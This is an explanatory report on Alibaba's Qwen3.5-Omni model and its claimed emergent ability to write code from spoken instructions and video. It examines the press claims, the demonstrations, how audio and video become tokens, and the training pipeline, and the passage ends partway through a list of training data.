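# Qwen3.5-Omni writing code from spoken instructions and video without targeted training

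## What are Qwen3.5-Omni and vibe coding?

On 30 March 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni, a model that takes in text, images, audio and video. The team said the model could write working code from a spoken request and a video. They called this "Audio-Visual Vibe Coding" and described it as an emergent capability that appeared as they scaled up training, without specific training for the task.

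Qwen3.5-Omni is what the industry calls an omnimodal model, meaning that one network handles every kind of input, whereas older systems chained several tools together. Abdullahi (2026), in *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba's Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet*, wrote that the model responds "in kind", which slightly overstates its range, since it accepts four kinds of input but answers only in text and speech. Code counts as text, so the ability this report covers is taking in sound and video and producing text. Qwen calls the part of the model that writes text the Thinker and the part that produces speech the Talker, and only the Thinker matters for coding.

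### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run, alter or study the model without asking its maker.

The model works on tokens, short pieces of text drawn from a fixed list. A typed request such as "build a snake game" might be four tokens, one for each word, while a rare word like "omnimodal" would probably break into two or three. Program code breaks up the same way. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), this model's list has about 250,000 entries, up from 150,000. The model writes one token at a time, using everything so far to compute what is likely to come next.

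Because sound and pictures are not text, a smaller network called an encoder turns each stretch of sound or patch of an image into a list of numbers, in the same form as the list that stands for a text token. The audio encoder in Qwen3.5-Omni produces one list for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound. A ten-second spoken request therefore reaches the Thinker as about 62 lists, while the same words typed out might take thirty tokens. The Thinker then processes typed words, speech and video frames in a single sequence.

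Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model sees an enormous amount of material and learns to predict it. For example, given the start of a function that adds two numbers, it has to predict the final "b" in "return a + b". With enough practice, a model learns a lot about how programs are written before anyone asks it to write one. Qwen pretrained Qwen3.5-Omni on text, images, audio and video together, including more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material.

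Post-training then turns the pretrained model into one that answers requests. Developers train it on worked examples, such as a request for a function that sorts a list, paired with a good function. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score might depend on whether the code passes its tests. Post-trained models are often labelled "instruct", as every version of Qwen3.5-Omni is.

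In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another. For example, a team could train a teacher model only on programming, have it solve fifty thousand exercises, and then train a more general model on the solutions. The general model picks up much of the teacher's skill without going through the same training. Qwen did something similar, with separate teachers for areas that included coding, vision and audio. It then used distillation again to bring the model's answers to spoken questions closer to its answers to typed ones.

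Qwen3.5-Omni is said to write code from spoken instructions and video without targeted training, that is, without training on examples of that task. Such an example would pair a recording of someone describing a program over a video with the finished program. Qwen did train the model on code, speech and video, but reportedly not on examples that combine them in this way.

### Vibe coding, typed and filmed

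Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025 to describe his own habit of programming with an AI assistant so that he could "forget that the code even exists". He told Composer, the assistant in the code editor Cursor, what he wanted and accepted every change without reading the edits. He pasted error messages back in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. If a bug remained, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He made even small requests this way, such as "decrease the padding on the sidebar by half", rather than find the right line and change it himself. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the post at length on 6 February, and Tsai (2025), in *Vibe Coding*, links to the original.

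In *Vibe Coding*, Fowler (2026) defines the practice as telling a language model what to build, trying out the result and asking for changes, without ever looking at the code. People who cannot program can work this way. Fowler says the software often has problems with correctness, security and maintenance, and so recommends the method for disposable programs with few users.

Other people used the phrase more loosely almost from the start, often for any AI-assisted programming. Willison called this "semantic diffusion", which happens when people adopt a popular term without regard for its original meaning. Karpathy replied that definitions would take some time to settle.

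The Qwen team extends the term further, using "Audio-Visual Vibe Coding" for a model's ability to generate executable code directly from audio-visual instructions. For Karpathy and Fowler, vibe coding is a way of working in which a person ignores the code. An engineer who recorded a request and then checked every line of the result would still be using the ability Qwen describes. Qwen's label also has little to do with quality and covers both throwaway toys and serious applications, though the snake game in its demonstrations is the sort of program Fowler has in mind.

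Speech was part of vibe coding from the beginning. In the same post, Karpathy mentioned that he mostly talked to Composer through SuperWhisper, a dictation program, and barely touched the keyboard. His setup was a cascade, a chain of separate tools in which SuperWhisper transcribed his speech and the coding model received only the text. Qwen3.5-Omni is new in that it processes the speech audio itself, through its encoder, and also takes video.

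A transcript keeps the words of a spoken request but loses tone, hesitation, background noise and timing. For most coding requests, losing the first three probably matters little, but timing can be important. If a user films a web page, points at a button and says "make this one bigger", the transcript doesn't show which button "this one" refers to. Qwen3.5-Omni receives the sound and video frames interleaved with time stamps, so its input at least contains the information needed to work out which button the user meant. Only tests can show whether the model uses that information well.

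Video adds information that is tedious to type. A written request for a game has to spell out how fast things move, what happens when they collide and how the score goes up. A few seconds of video can show all of that, while a screenshot, which many coding models already accept, shows only the layout. But a clip shows only the rules that came up while it was recorded. If the player never lost, the clip doesn't show what the program should do when the player loses. It also doesn't show how the code should be organised. The spoken part of the request has to supply those details, or the model has to guess.

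### The release

Alibaba announced the model in a statement on 30 March, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils upgraded AI with video coding, voice cloning* (2026) reported the next day. Alibaba named three variants, Plus, Flash and Light. The technical report, which followed in April, covers only Plus and Flash, so its benchmark scores don't show what Light can do.

The team says the model has "hundreds of billions of parameters" but gives no exact count. Flash is considerably smaller than Plus, and faster. By the team's theoretical figures, Flash takes 235 milliseconds to begin a spoken reply to a spoken question, and Plus takes 435. When the input includes video, the delays rise to 426 and 651 milliseconds. These figures cover only the time before speech begins, and a user would wait much longer for a whole program.

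Plus and Flash both have a context window of 256,000 tokens, which is the amount of material the model can take into account at one time. Qwen states that this is enough for more than ten hours of audio. At one token per 160 milliseconds, ten hours takes 225,000 tokens, which fits. Video fills the window much faster, and the stated capacity is a little over 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes, at 720p (high definition) and one frame per second. That is enough for a short demonstration of an app, but not for an hour-long design meeting at the same settings. One frame per second is also slow for anything that moves quickly. The model can sample frames at other rates, though more frames use up more of the window.

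Users can reach the model through Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to Alibaba's servers and get answers back. The team also put up demos that run in a browser on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites where developers share models.

Nobody could download Qwen3.5-Omni at launch. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* noted that Alibaba had published no weights and named no licence, a break from its practice for Qwen3-Omni and the Qwen3.5 text models. Only six weeks earlier, on 16 February, Alibaba (2026) had published the weights of the largest Qwen3.5 model, which has 397 billion parameters.

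Alibaba does not seem to have released Qwen3.5-Omni's weights as of early December 2026. It still releases other models openly. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported one such release on 4 December, and the latest activity on Qwen's *Collections* page at Hugging Face concerned the same Qwen4 family. The Omni line looks like an exception. When a successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, came out in September, Alibaba offered it on its own platform. The Chinese-language report 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026) lists two accompanying tools that Alibaba made open source but mentions no weights for the model.

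This limits what outsiders can find out about the coding claim. They can send the model recordings and score the programs it returns, but they cannot examine how it processes a spoken request, and they depend on Alibaba to keep the same version running. Published weights would help with both problems but would not reveal whether the training data included some examples of audio-visual coding. Checking that would require the data or a full account of it from Qwen.

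### Earlier Omni models

Qwen3.5-Omni is the third generation of its line. Qwen2.5-Omni, from early 2025, introduced the division into Thinker and Talker. The version of Qwen2.5-Omni in Qwen's comparisons has 7 billion parameters.

Qwen3-Omni followed with 30 billion parameters. Its technical report dates from September 2025. The Decoder says the model launched in April of that year, apparently in error, perhaps confusing it with the Qwen3 text models, which did come out in April. An online summary of the technical report, *Qwen3 OmniTechnicalReport*, lists the main changes. Both halves of the model became a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on any given token, reducing the computation needed to run a large model. Qwen also trained a new audio encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of sound.

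The team doubled that figure to 40 million hours for Qwen3.5-Omni. The context window grew from 32,000 tokens to 256,000, and speech recognition expanded from 19 languages and dialects to 113. Total parameters rose from 30 billion to hundreds of billions. The team also built the new model on Qwen3.5, a more recent language model that could already write code from typed requests.

The Qwen Team lists audio-visual vibe coding among the capabilities that are new since Qwen3-Omni. The newer model is larger, was trained on far more speech, and started from a model that was better at programming. With so many changes in about six months, comparing the two generations isn't enough to determine which change produced the capability.

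## What did Alibaba claim and demonstrate?

Alibaba wrote only a few sentences about where the capability came from, and none of them describes the training data. The claim that the model learned the skill without specific training seems to have come from the press, though it is often credited to the Qwen team.

### What the Qwen team wrote

In the abstract of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the team writes that it "observed the emergence of a new capability in omnimodal models", namely coding directly from audio-visual instructions. In the introduction, the team calls this "an emergent capability" and adds that the code is "executable" and that the model produces it "without external orchestration", which rules out a cascade of separate tools. In the conclusion, the team mentions "audio-visual code generation" as one of the model's abilities but does not call it emergent.

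The Qwen team never writes that it kept examples of audio-visual coding out of the training data. The abstract uses the word "observed", which means that people at Qwen noticed the model doing this but doesn't establish when. If they noticed it in a half-trained model, they could have added examples to strengthen the skill before release, and the sentence in the abstract would still be true. By launch day the skill had a name, a demo video and a place in the feature list, so Qwen probably had time to do this, though there is no evidence that it did.

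In the introduction, the team also presents the capability as "enabled by" five technical upgrades, which fits poorly with it being a surprise. Two of the five, a new way of encoding speech and a method for keeping text and speech in step while the model talks, affect only spoken output and can't have helped the model write code. The sentence covers several new capabilities at once and is probably loosely worded. The team comes closest to explaining the capability in the conclusion, where it suggests that "scaling native omnimodal training" can produce systems that perceive, reason and act. Scaling here means training larger models on more material.

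The technical report came out in April, so the first reporters worked from the launch material of 30 March. This included a post on Qwen's blog, "Qwen3.5-Omni: Scaling Up, Toward Native Omni-Modal AGI", and a ten-part thread from Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research arm. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The Korean outlet Digital Today quotes the thread's opening and says that users of the coding feature show the model something and explain aloud the functions they want. AIgazine's *Qwen3.5-Omni* paraphrases the same announcement, saying that a user describes an idea to the camera and gets back a website or a basic application. Neither passage explains how the model learned to do this.

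The launch post very likely made the same claim as the technical report's abstract. Abdullahi quotes Qwen at more length, in a sentence that describes "directly performing coding based on audio-visual instructions" and then names the skill. The abstract uses the same wording, so Qwen probably reused its launch text. Abdullahi also writes that the team "observed" an "emergent capability", and The Decoder puts "emergent capability" in quotation marks too.

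The phrase "native multimodal scaling" probably also came from Alibaba. The Decoder calls the skill a byproduct of it, and the phrase also appears in The Tech Revolutionist's *From Prompt to Prototype* (2026), a promotional article. If Qwen told reporters that the skill came from scaling, they could easily have gone on to write that nobody had trained the model for it.

### How the wording hardened

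The claim also changed slightly on social media. Smith's *Qwen3.5-Omni Demonstrates 'Audio-Visual Vibe Coding' as an Emergent Ability* reports a post on X in which the developer Hasan Töre called the skill "mind-blowing" and wrote "No specific training." The table compares these versions with Qwen's own.

| Source | Wording | What it implies about training |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | "observed the emergence of a new capability" | Nothing definite |
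| Töre, as reported by Smith | "No specific training" | Qwen did not aim training at this task |
| Abdullahi | "a surprise skill the developers didn't even specifically train it for" | The same, and the developers were surprised |
| The Decoder, in the article | "The skill wasn't specifically trained" | Qwen did not aim training at this task |
| The Decoder, in the headline | "without anyone training it to" | Nobody trained the model to do this at all |
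| Smith, explaining the claim | Not fine-tuned on data pairing audio and visual inputs with code | Qwen used no such pairs in fine-tuning |

Only the statement in the first row comes from Qwen. The Decoder reports the team's claim that the capability emerged during scaling, then says two sentences later, without attribution, that it wasn't specifically trained. Abdullahi makes an equivalent statement without giving a source. *Qwen3.5-Omni is here! Scaling up to a Native Omni-modal AGI* (Dogra, 2026), a long walk-through published one day after the announcement, describes the coding feature without making any claim about training.

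None of these writers quotes a plain statement from Qwen that it used no audio-visual coding data, which would have been the obvious line to quote if it existed. "Not specifically trained" is therefore most likely a paraphrase of "emergent", though some doubt remains because the press quotes only fragments of the launch post.

The two main news stories, from The Decoder and Abdullahi, may not be independent either. Both call the skill a "trick" and use a form of "specifically train". They could have drawn on the same launch material, or one could have borrowed from the other, so their agreement adds little evidence.

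The Decoder's headline goes further than its article. Someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that the model learned to program by itself, when at most the combination of code with speech and video went untrained. Abdullahi's subheading calls the skill a trick "nobody programmed", but that doesn't distinguish it from a language model's other skills, such as translating French. Nearly all of them come from training, whether or not anyone planned them.

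The most exact version of the claim, Smith's statement about paired data, has the weakest basis. Smith's article bases it on a short social media post, which the article says came with no detailed demonstration. The article is also labelled as AI-generated and contains errors. For instance, it dates the model's release to mid-2025 and suggests that the model works without separate encoders, when it has one for sound and another for images and video.

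Qwen's words plausibly mean that the team did not set out to teach audio-visual coding and was pleased to find that the model could do it. The technical report does not support the stronger reading, that the training material contained no examples of it, and Qwen itself might not know whether it did. The more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material could include programming lessons in which someone talks through a design while the code appears on screen.

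### The snake game

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni and two other models in three days. According to SuanNi's overview, the other two were an image generator and a model with improved performance as a coding agent. Qwen published short videos demonstrating Qwen3.5-Omni. Dogra describes several of them, including one in which the model follows technical instructions given in a video and generates or refines code. Dogra does not identify the program, so this may be one of the two demonstrations below.

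The Decoder describes, in one sentence, a demonstration in which Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the largest version, built a snake game from a verbal description and a video clip. The Decoder calls the game "working" but does not say whether a journalist played it or only saw it running in Qwen's video. It also does not report what the speaker said or what the clip showed, which might have been someone playing an existing snake game, a drawing, or just the speaker's face.

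In a snake game, the player steers a line around a grid. The line grows each time it reaches food, and the game ends when it hits a wall or itself. Snake is a common programming exercise, and public code collections contain many versions, so a model that recognizes the word "snake" can write the whole program from what it learned in text. If the speaker used that word, the demonstration shows that the model understood the speech and could produce a familiar game, but the video might have contributed nothing.

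The test would be much more informative if the clip showed a snake that shrinks when it eats and the speaker said only "make me this game". An ordinary snake game would then be a failure, and a program with the odd rule would show that the model had taken the rule from the video.

Anyone repeating the demonstration would also need to know how the speech reached the model. According to Dogra, Alibaba's standard API accepts text plus one other type of input, such as audio or video. A clip with the request on its soundtrack would fit that rule, but a silent clip with a separate voice recording apparently would not.

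### The hand-drawn web page

Abdullahi gives the fullest account of the other demonstration. A user held a hand-drawn sketch up to a camera, and the model turned it into a working web page in React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces. The user then asked aloud for changes such as larger buttons or a different layout, and the model updated the code.

Abdullahi calls these "real-world tests" but doesn't say who ran them or where. They were probably Alibaba's own. The Tech Revolutionist describes almost the same scene, in which a designer shows a handwritten product sketch to the camera and explains its functions. It says the result can be an interface for a website, an app or a mini-game. AIgazine's paraphrase of the announcement describes a similar scene. Only Abdullahi mentions React and the spoken revisions. None of the three reproduces the sketch or the user's words.

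It's also unclear from the accounts what "working" means. The page might only load and look like the drawing, or its buttons might also do what the user described, such as adding an item to a list and keeping it there after a reload.

It is also unclear whether the exchange was live. Abdullahi writes that the model updated the code "in real time" as the user spoke. But the Qwen sentence that Abdullahi quotes goes on to list the feature under the "Offline API", which takes a complete request and returns an answer. Alibaba offers a separate service for continuous audio and video conversations. The user may have recorded each change and sent it as a new request, with the pauses cut from the video. However, the introduction to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* connects the capability with "real-time queries", so the exchange may have been live.

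The sketch is better evidence than the snake game that the model used its visual input. A spoken request rarely specifies where every box and button goes, so the model would need the picture to match the drawing's layout. But a photograph of the sketch would carry the same information, and the later requests for bigger buttons were spoken. As described, neither demonstration requires the model to follow events over time, which is the main advantage of video over a photograph. Video is therefore the part of audio-visual vibe coding with the least public evidence.

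### What the demonstrations leave out

The published accounts don't include the full prompts, so the model may also have received typed instructions, such as "write a single HTML file" or a list of the game's rules. In a video Google released in December 2023, for example, its Gemini model appeared to chat with a person about things happening on camera, but Google confirmed that its staff had used still frames and typed prompts. Nothing suggests that Alibaba did the same, but only the full input could rule it out.

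The accounts don't give the number of attempts either, which matters because even a model that usually fails can produce a good video. If it succeeds at a request one time in five, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A team that makes ten recordings and publishes the best one would therefore have a good video about 89% of the time.

Even if Qwen had committed in advance to publishing its first attempt, one success would be weak evidence of reliability. It would rule out only success rates below 5%, at the 95% confidence level researchers commonly use. Ten successes in ten attempts would rule out rates below about 74%. The difference matters to users because a tool that works three times in four is useful for quick prototypes, while one that works one time in twenty mostly wastes their time.

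The accounts describe no failures, which would be especially useful for identifying the step that went wrong. A snake game with the wrong rules could mean that the model misheard the speaker or missed something in the clip, while a program that crashes on opening suggests a coding error.

The code is also missing, so a programmer can't check whether the snake game was a standard version or followed details of the clip, or whether anyone repaired the code by hand before filming.

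The most useful addition would be a control that gives the model the same request in another form. For the snake game, Qwen could have run the model on the speech alone, on the clip alone, and on the clip with the request typed. If the speech alone produced an equally good game, the clip didn't improve the result. If the typed request produced a clearly better game, the difference would show how much quality the model loses when the request is spoken. For the web page, the natural comparison is a photograph of the sketch with a typed description, which many older models can handle.

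Some of the first writers noticed these gaps. Smith says a reproducible demonstration, a success rate and a comparison with other models are still needed, and Dogra concludes that it "remains to be seen" whether the model delivers the quality on display. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* introduces audio-visual vibe coding alongside the model's ability to use tools. It gives a tool-use score of 57.2% on the OmniGAIA benchmark, but no score or worked example for audio-visual vibe coding.

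Even a hand-picked demonstration can show that a model is able to do something, because that claim needs only one real success. If Qwen's videos show what they appear to show, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus can take a spoken request with a picture or clip and return a program that runs. Accounts of the snake game mention only the Plus version, so it is not certain that the smaller Flash and Light versions can do the same.

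The videos can't support the claim that Qwen3.5-Omni had no targeted training for this task, because a model trained on many filmed requests, each paired with finished code, could produce the same snake game.

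## How does the model turn speech and video into code?

Suppose someone records a 60-second 720p video of a hand-drawn sketch of a web page while describing the page aloud, much as in Alibaba's demonstration. Qwen3.5-Omni runs the sound and pictures through separate encoders, merges their output into one sequence ordered by time, and writes the code as a continuation of that sequence.

The Thinker, which writes the text, is a language model with the same design as Qwen3.5, with the two encoders attached to its input. It passes its text and some of its internal numbers to the Talker. The Qwen team describes no path from the Talker back to the Thinker, so turning speech off should not change the code.

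### The soundtrack

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements. Qwen's software first converts the soundtrack to 16,000 measurements a second (16 kHz), or 960,000 for the clip. It then computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the software takes a 25-millisecond slice, measures its energy in 128 pitch bands, moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. This yields 100 spectrogram frames a second, or 6,000 for the clip.

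The audio encoder, which Qwen calls AuT (Audio Transformer), shortens the list. Four blocks of convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring values, cut the number of frames 16-fold, presumably by halving it four times. This turns 100 frames a second into 6.25 tokens a second, or 375 tokens for the 60-second clip. Each token covers only 160 milliseconds, which is often shorter than a syllable, and a fragment of "button" isn't enough to identify the word. Further layers therefore let each token draw on the sound around it.

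Qwen has halved this rate twice since Qwen2.5-Omni. One audio token covered about 40 milliseconds in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and 80 in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), so the same clip would have taken 1,500 tokens in the first model and 750 in the second. The coarser tokens don't seem to prevent accurate speech recognition. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus gets 1.11% of words wrong on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard test made from English audiobooks. Someone mumbling about a sketch and naming software libraries would be harder to understand than an audiobook reader.

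At this rate, the stated maximum of ten hours of audio takes up 225,000 of the 262,144 tokens in the context window, leaving about 37,000 for instructions, time stamps and the reply. But according to Alibaba Cloud's API guide, *Qwen-Omni*, customers can only send audio files of up to three hours and videos of up to one hour. Alibaba Cloud also charges for seven audio tokens a second rather than 6.25, so it would bill the 60-second clip as 420 tokens.

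### The pictures

A phone typically records 30 frames a second, and the model uses only a small fraction of them. Qwen's 400-second limit on video assumes one frame a second, but the team also says that the model samples at a "dynamic frame rate", chosen to keep as much of the video as possible while staying aligned with the sound. The team doesn't give the rule for setting that rate.

Alibaba Cloud's code for estimating the size of an API request samples two frames a second by default, up to 2,048 frames. At that rate, the example comes to 120 frames. The 400-second limit is based on one frame a second. Because 2,048 frames at two a second cover only about 17 minutes, the code has to sample longer videos less often. An hour-long video gets roughly one frame every 1.8 seconds.

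Qwen3.5-Omni takes its vision encoder from Qwen3.5. The encoder, which uses the SigLIP2 architecture, cuts a picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier model for text, images and video, describes a small network that then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring squares into one token. For Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba Cloud counts one token for every 32 × 32 pixels. It first shrinks video frames to save tokens. A 720p frame (1280 × 720 pixels) becomes 1056 × 576, so it takes 33 × 18 = 594 tokens.

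The encoder also appears to combine frames in pairs. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate events in video, describes this in the older Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoder merges every two consecutive frames. Alibaba Cloud also counts frames in pairs in its estimate for Qwen3.5-Omni. By that count, the 120 frames make 60 pairs, one for each second of the clip.

| Part of the request | Calculation | Tokens |
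|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 60 pairs × 594 | 35,640 |
| Sound | 60 seconds × 6.25 | 375 |
| Time stamps | 60 stamps × about 7 | about 420 |
| Total | | about 36,400 |

The clip fills about 14% of the context window, and the pictures account for 98% of that. The number of tokens per time stamp is an estimate, but doubling it would hardly change the total.

Pairing frames also helps explain the 400-second limit. A 720p frame at its original size covers 900 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, and each pair of frames uses one token per square. At one frame a second, that is 900 tokens every two seconds, or 450 a second. Alibaba Cloud caps the pictures in one request at 180,224 tokens, enough for just over 400 seconds. Without pairing, 400 frames would need 360,000 tokens, well over the whole context window.

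The API can accept an hour of video because it shrinks the frames further as the video gets longer. With 1,024 pairs under the same cap, each pair gets at most 176 tokens, and a 720p frame shrinks to about 544 × 288 pixels. That resolution may be enough to follow who is speaking in a meeting, but small handwriting would probably be illegible.

Users who need more detail can raise the limit on frame size. For fine-grained analysis, Alibaba Cloud recommends clips of no more than two minutes, with up to 2,073,600 pixels per frame (full HD, 1920 × 1080). At full HD, the sketch clip would take about 121,500 picture tokens, more than three times as many as before.

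A single 720p photograph of the sketch would take only 882 tokens by Alibaba Cloud's estimate. It would also be sharper than the default video frames, because the API doesn't shrink a photograph of that size. If the drawing never changes, the video mostly repeats the same picture, and a photograph with a voice recording would be enough, at about 1,300 tokens. The video is worth the extra tokens when something moves, such as a finger pointing at part of the page.

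### What slow sampling loses

Two frames a second is plenty for a sketch lying on a table, but a game is harder to follow. If the snake in a snake game moves eight squares a second, it moves four squares between sampled frames, or eight at one frame a second. Its speed is easy to work out if it travels in a straight line, but if it turns twice between frames, the video sample doesn't show its route, and it may have eaten something on the way.

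The sampled frames capture whatever stays on the screen, such as the score, the snake's length or a "game over" message, but they can miss brief events. In a tennis game where the ball crosses the screen in one second, two frames per crossing are unlikely to show how the angle of the bounce depends on where the ball hits the bat. Sampling can also misrepresent repeating changes. A light that flashes exactly twice a second would be at the same point in its cycle in every sampled frame, so it would look permanently on or off.

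The soundtrack can fill some of these gaps, since the model gets more than three audio tokens for every sampled frame. If the game beeps whenever the snake eats, the sound marks the moment more precisely than the frames do.

If the model was writing an ordinary snake game from memory, none of this would have been a problem in the demonstration The Decoder described.

A higher frame rate helps with fast movement. Alibaba Cloud's guide says the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, gives stable results at up to 15 frames a second, and recommends raising the rate for fast-moving material. At that rate the snake would move about half a square between frames. But a one-minute clip would contain 450 pairs, and under the same cap each pair could have only about 400 tokens, so the pictures would be less sharp than at the default rate. The guide doesn't make the same recommendation for Qwen3.5-Omni.

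### Matching "this button" to a frame

Suppose the speaker taps a box in the lower right of the sketch 31 seconds into the clip and says "make this button green". To get the request right, the model has to connect the word "this", which takes up one or two audio tokens, with the finger, which appears in a few of the 594 picture tokens for that second.

Qwen makes this easier by interleaving the sound and the pictures, so that tokens from the same moment sit close together in the sequence. In the example, the Thinker would receive a time stamp, the picture tokens for one second, about six audio tokens, and then the next time stamp. The order of the tokens between time stamps is a guess based on *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, where the team cut videos into two-second chunks and put the pictures before the sound. In Qwen3-Omni, the team dropped the fixed chunks and aligned the two streams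 by numbering their tokens on a shared clock.

Qwen3.5-Omni still has this clock. Each token has position numbers, and the one for time goes up by one every 160 milliseconds, so sound and pictures from second 31 both have a time number of about 194. Picture tokens also have numbers for height and width, which place the finger in the lower right of the frame.

The Qwen team found two weaknesses in relying on the clock alone. In long videos, the numbers became large and widely spaced, which made it harder for the model to relate distant events. The method also required training videos at many different frame rates, which were expensive to prepare. To address these problems, the team wrote the time as ordinary text before each group of picture tokens. The team had already used this method in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, which gives the example `<3.0 seconds>`. Qwen3.5-Omni also has timestamps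 at random intervals in its audio.

Written time stamps use some of the context window, but the Thinker can process them like any other digits in a text, and they sit right next to the frames they describe. *TimeLens* tests an alternative that lists the times of all the frames in a sentence at the start of the prompt. The model would then have to count through the frames to find the one at 31 seconds.

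The Thinker combines the word and the picture through attention, the step in which a language model weighs earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one. When it processes "this", it can give a high weight to the picture tokens that show the finger and the box beneath it. The model must have learned in training to detect the finger and work out where it points, because no separate program does this.

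Only some of the Thinker's layers work this way. Others use a method called Gated DeltaNet to save time on long inputs. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the report on the successor, explains that this method condenses everything so far into a fixed-size summary, while the attention layers keep direct access to individual tokens. Finding one fingertip among 36,000 tokens therefore probably depends mostly on the attention layers.

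The model can't use a gesture that falls between sampled frames. If a finger touches the page for 0.3 seconds, the chance that a frame captures it is 60% at two frames a second and 30% at one. Holding the finger still for half a second guarantees a capture at the default rate of two frames a second. People also tend to point slightly before or after they say "this", so the frame that shows the gesture may belong to the previous or next group.

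It probably also matters whether the speech and pictures arrive in the same file. At launch, the API accepted only one type of input besides text, according to the 31 March 2026 edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni*. The current guide allows any combination, so a user could now send a silent clip and a separate voice recording. But Qwen describes interleaving only for a video with its own soundtrack, and it numbers separate inputs one after the other. The word "this" would come after all 60 seconds of pictures, and the model would have to infer which moment it referred to. Talking while filming is therefore safer for requests that involve pointing.

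### Writing the program

Once the Thinker has processed the clip, it writes code one token at a time, as it writes any other text. For the sketch, the first few tokens might open an HTML page. Much later, after "background-color:", the audio tokens from second 31 should make "green" by far the most likely colour. Which button gets that colour depends on the picture tokens, while the punctuation depends on what the model learned about code.

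The model doesn't have to transcribe the speech or describe the sketch in writing first, as a cascade would. This avoids losing information between steps but makes mistakes harder to trace. If a button is red by mistake, the user can't check a transcript to see whether the model misheard the word or made an error in the code.

The Thinker also doesn't run the code it writes. A missing bracket goes unnoticed until the user opens the page, unless a developer has connected the model to a tool that can test programs.

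Qwen3.5-Omni also has no thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It can still plan the page in its reply, but the user then has to wait for the plan as well as the code. Thinking mode is on by default in Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. In one example in Alibaba Cloud's guide, that model wrote 469 tokens to summarise a recording, and 416 of them were reasoning.

Users wait mostly for the model to write the code. With video input and a single user, the Qwen team gives a theoretical speed of 54 tokens a second for Plus. A program of 3,000 tokens, perhaps 300 lines, would take 3,000 / 54 ≈ 56 seconds. The team puts the delay before the first token at 0.38 seconds, though it could be longer for a large file that arrives all at once. In a live conversation, the model can process the video in pieces as it arrives, so it does much of that work before the speaker finishes.

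The smaller Flash model writes 171 tokens a second and would finish the same program in about 18 seconds. When eight requests share the hardware, Plus takes about 40 milliseconds per token instead of 18.5, so the program would take two minutes. The API sends the text as the model writes it, so the user can watch the code appear, but a half-finished page usually won't work.

The Talker, which generates speech, isn't useful for writing code because few people want to hear code read aloud. Neither is ARIA, the Talker's method for synchronizing text and speech. Developers can set the API to return only text, and Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash without speech output.

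If the user then asks for a change, the earlier conversation, including the clip, has to be sent to the standard API again. After the first reply, that history comes to about 39,400 tokens. A ten-second spoken request adds only about 62, and a complete rewrite of the program adds another 3,000. At this rate, the context window has room for about 70 such revisions. If the user films a new one-minute clip each time, only six rounds fit in total.

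## What in its training could have taught it this?

The Qwen team's published outline of how it trained Qwen3.5-Omni gives the order of the stages and rough amounts of data, but doesn't list the coding datasets. It still accounts for most of the skills that audio-visual vibe coding requires. The team started from a model that could already turn a drawing into a web page, and later trained Qwen3.5-Omni to answer spoken questions the way it answers typed ones.

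### The starting point

Qwen3.5-Omni already had some programming ability when its training began. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, its Thinker and vision encoder started with the parameters of Qwen3.5, and only the audio encoder was new.

Qwen3.5 was already good at writing code. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.5*, gives scores for the base model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. It scored 79.3 out of 100 on EvalPlus, a set of short Python exercises with automatic tests, and 79.4 on MultiPL-E, a similar set in other programming languages. On a harder test based on bugs from real software projects, it scored 43.3. These results are for the version with 397 billion parameters. Omni-Plus probably started from that version, because the Qwen team compares the two and says its omnimodal models match Qwen counterparts of the same size.

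When Alibaba released Qwen3.5, it said the model could also turn hand-drawn interface sketches into working front-end code (the part of a program that the user sees and clicks on). The web-page demonstration of Qwen3.5-Omni involved the same kind of drawing and output, but added a camera and spoken instructions.

Alibaba was describing the finished Qwen3.5, but the Omni team seems to have started from the base version. If Qwen3.5 learned to handle sketches only in post-training, the base version wouldn't have had the skill, and Qwen would have had to teach it again. The launch post doesn't make clear at which stage Qwen3.5 learned this. It mentions more images, more video and a much wider range of reinforcement learning than before, but it doesn't describe any data that pairs pictures with code.

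The best clue is an earlier model, Qwen3-VL, which learned to write code from pictures during pretraining.

### Code from pictures in Qwen3-VL

In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the team describes two collections of code. One was plain text, reused from the Qwen3 language models and from Qwen3-Coder, a series that specialises in programming. The other combined pictures with code. The team took some of it from public datasets and generated the rest. It included:

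- screenshots of user interfaces with matching web pages in HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's content and appearance
- images with matching SVG, a format that describes a picture as editable code
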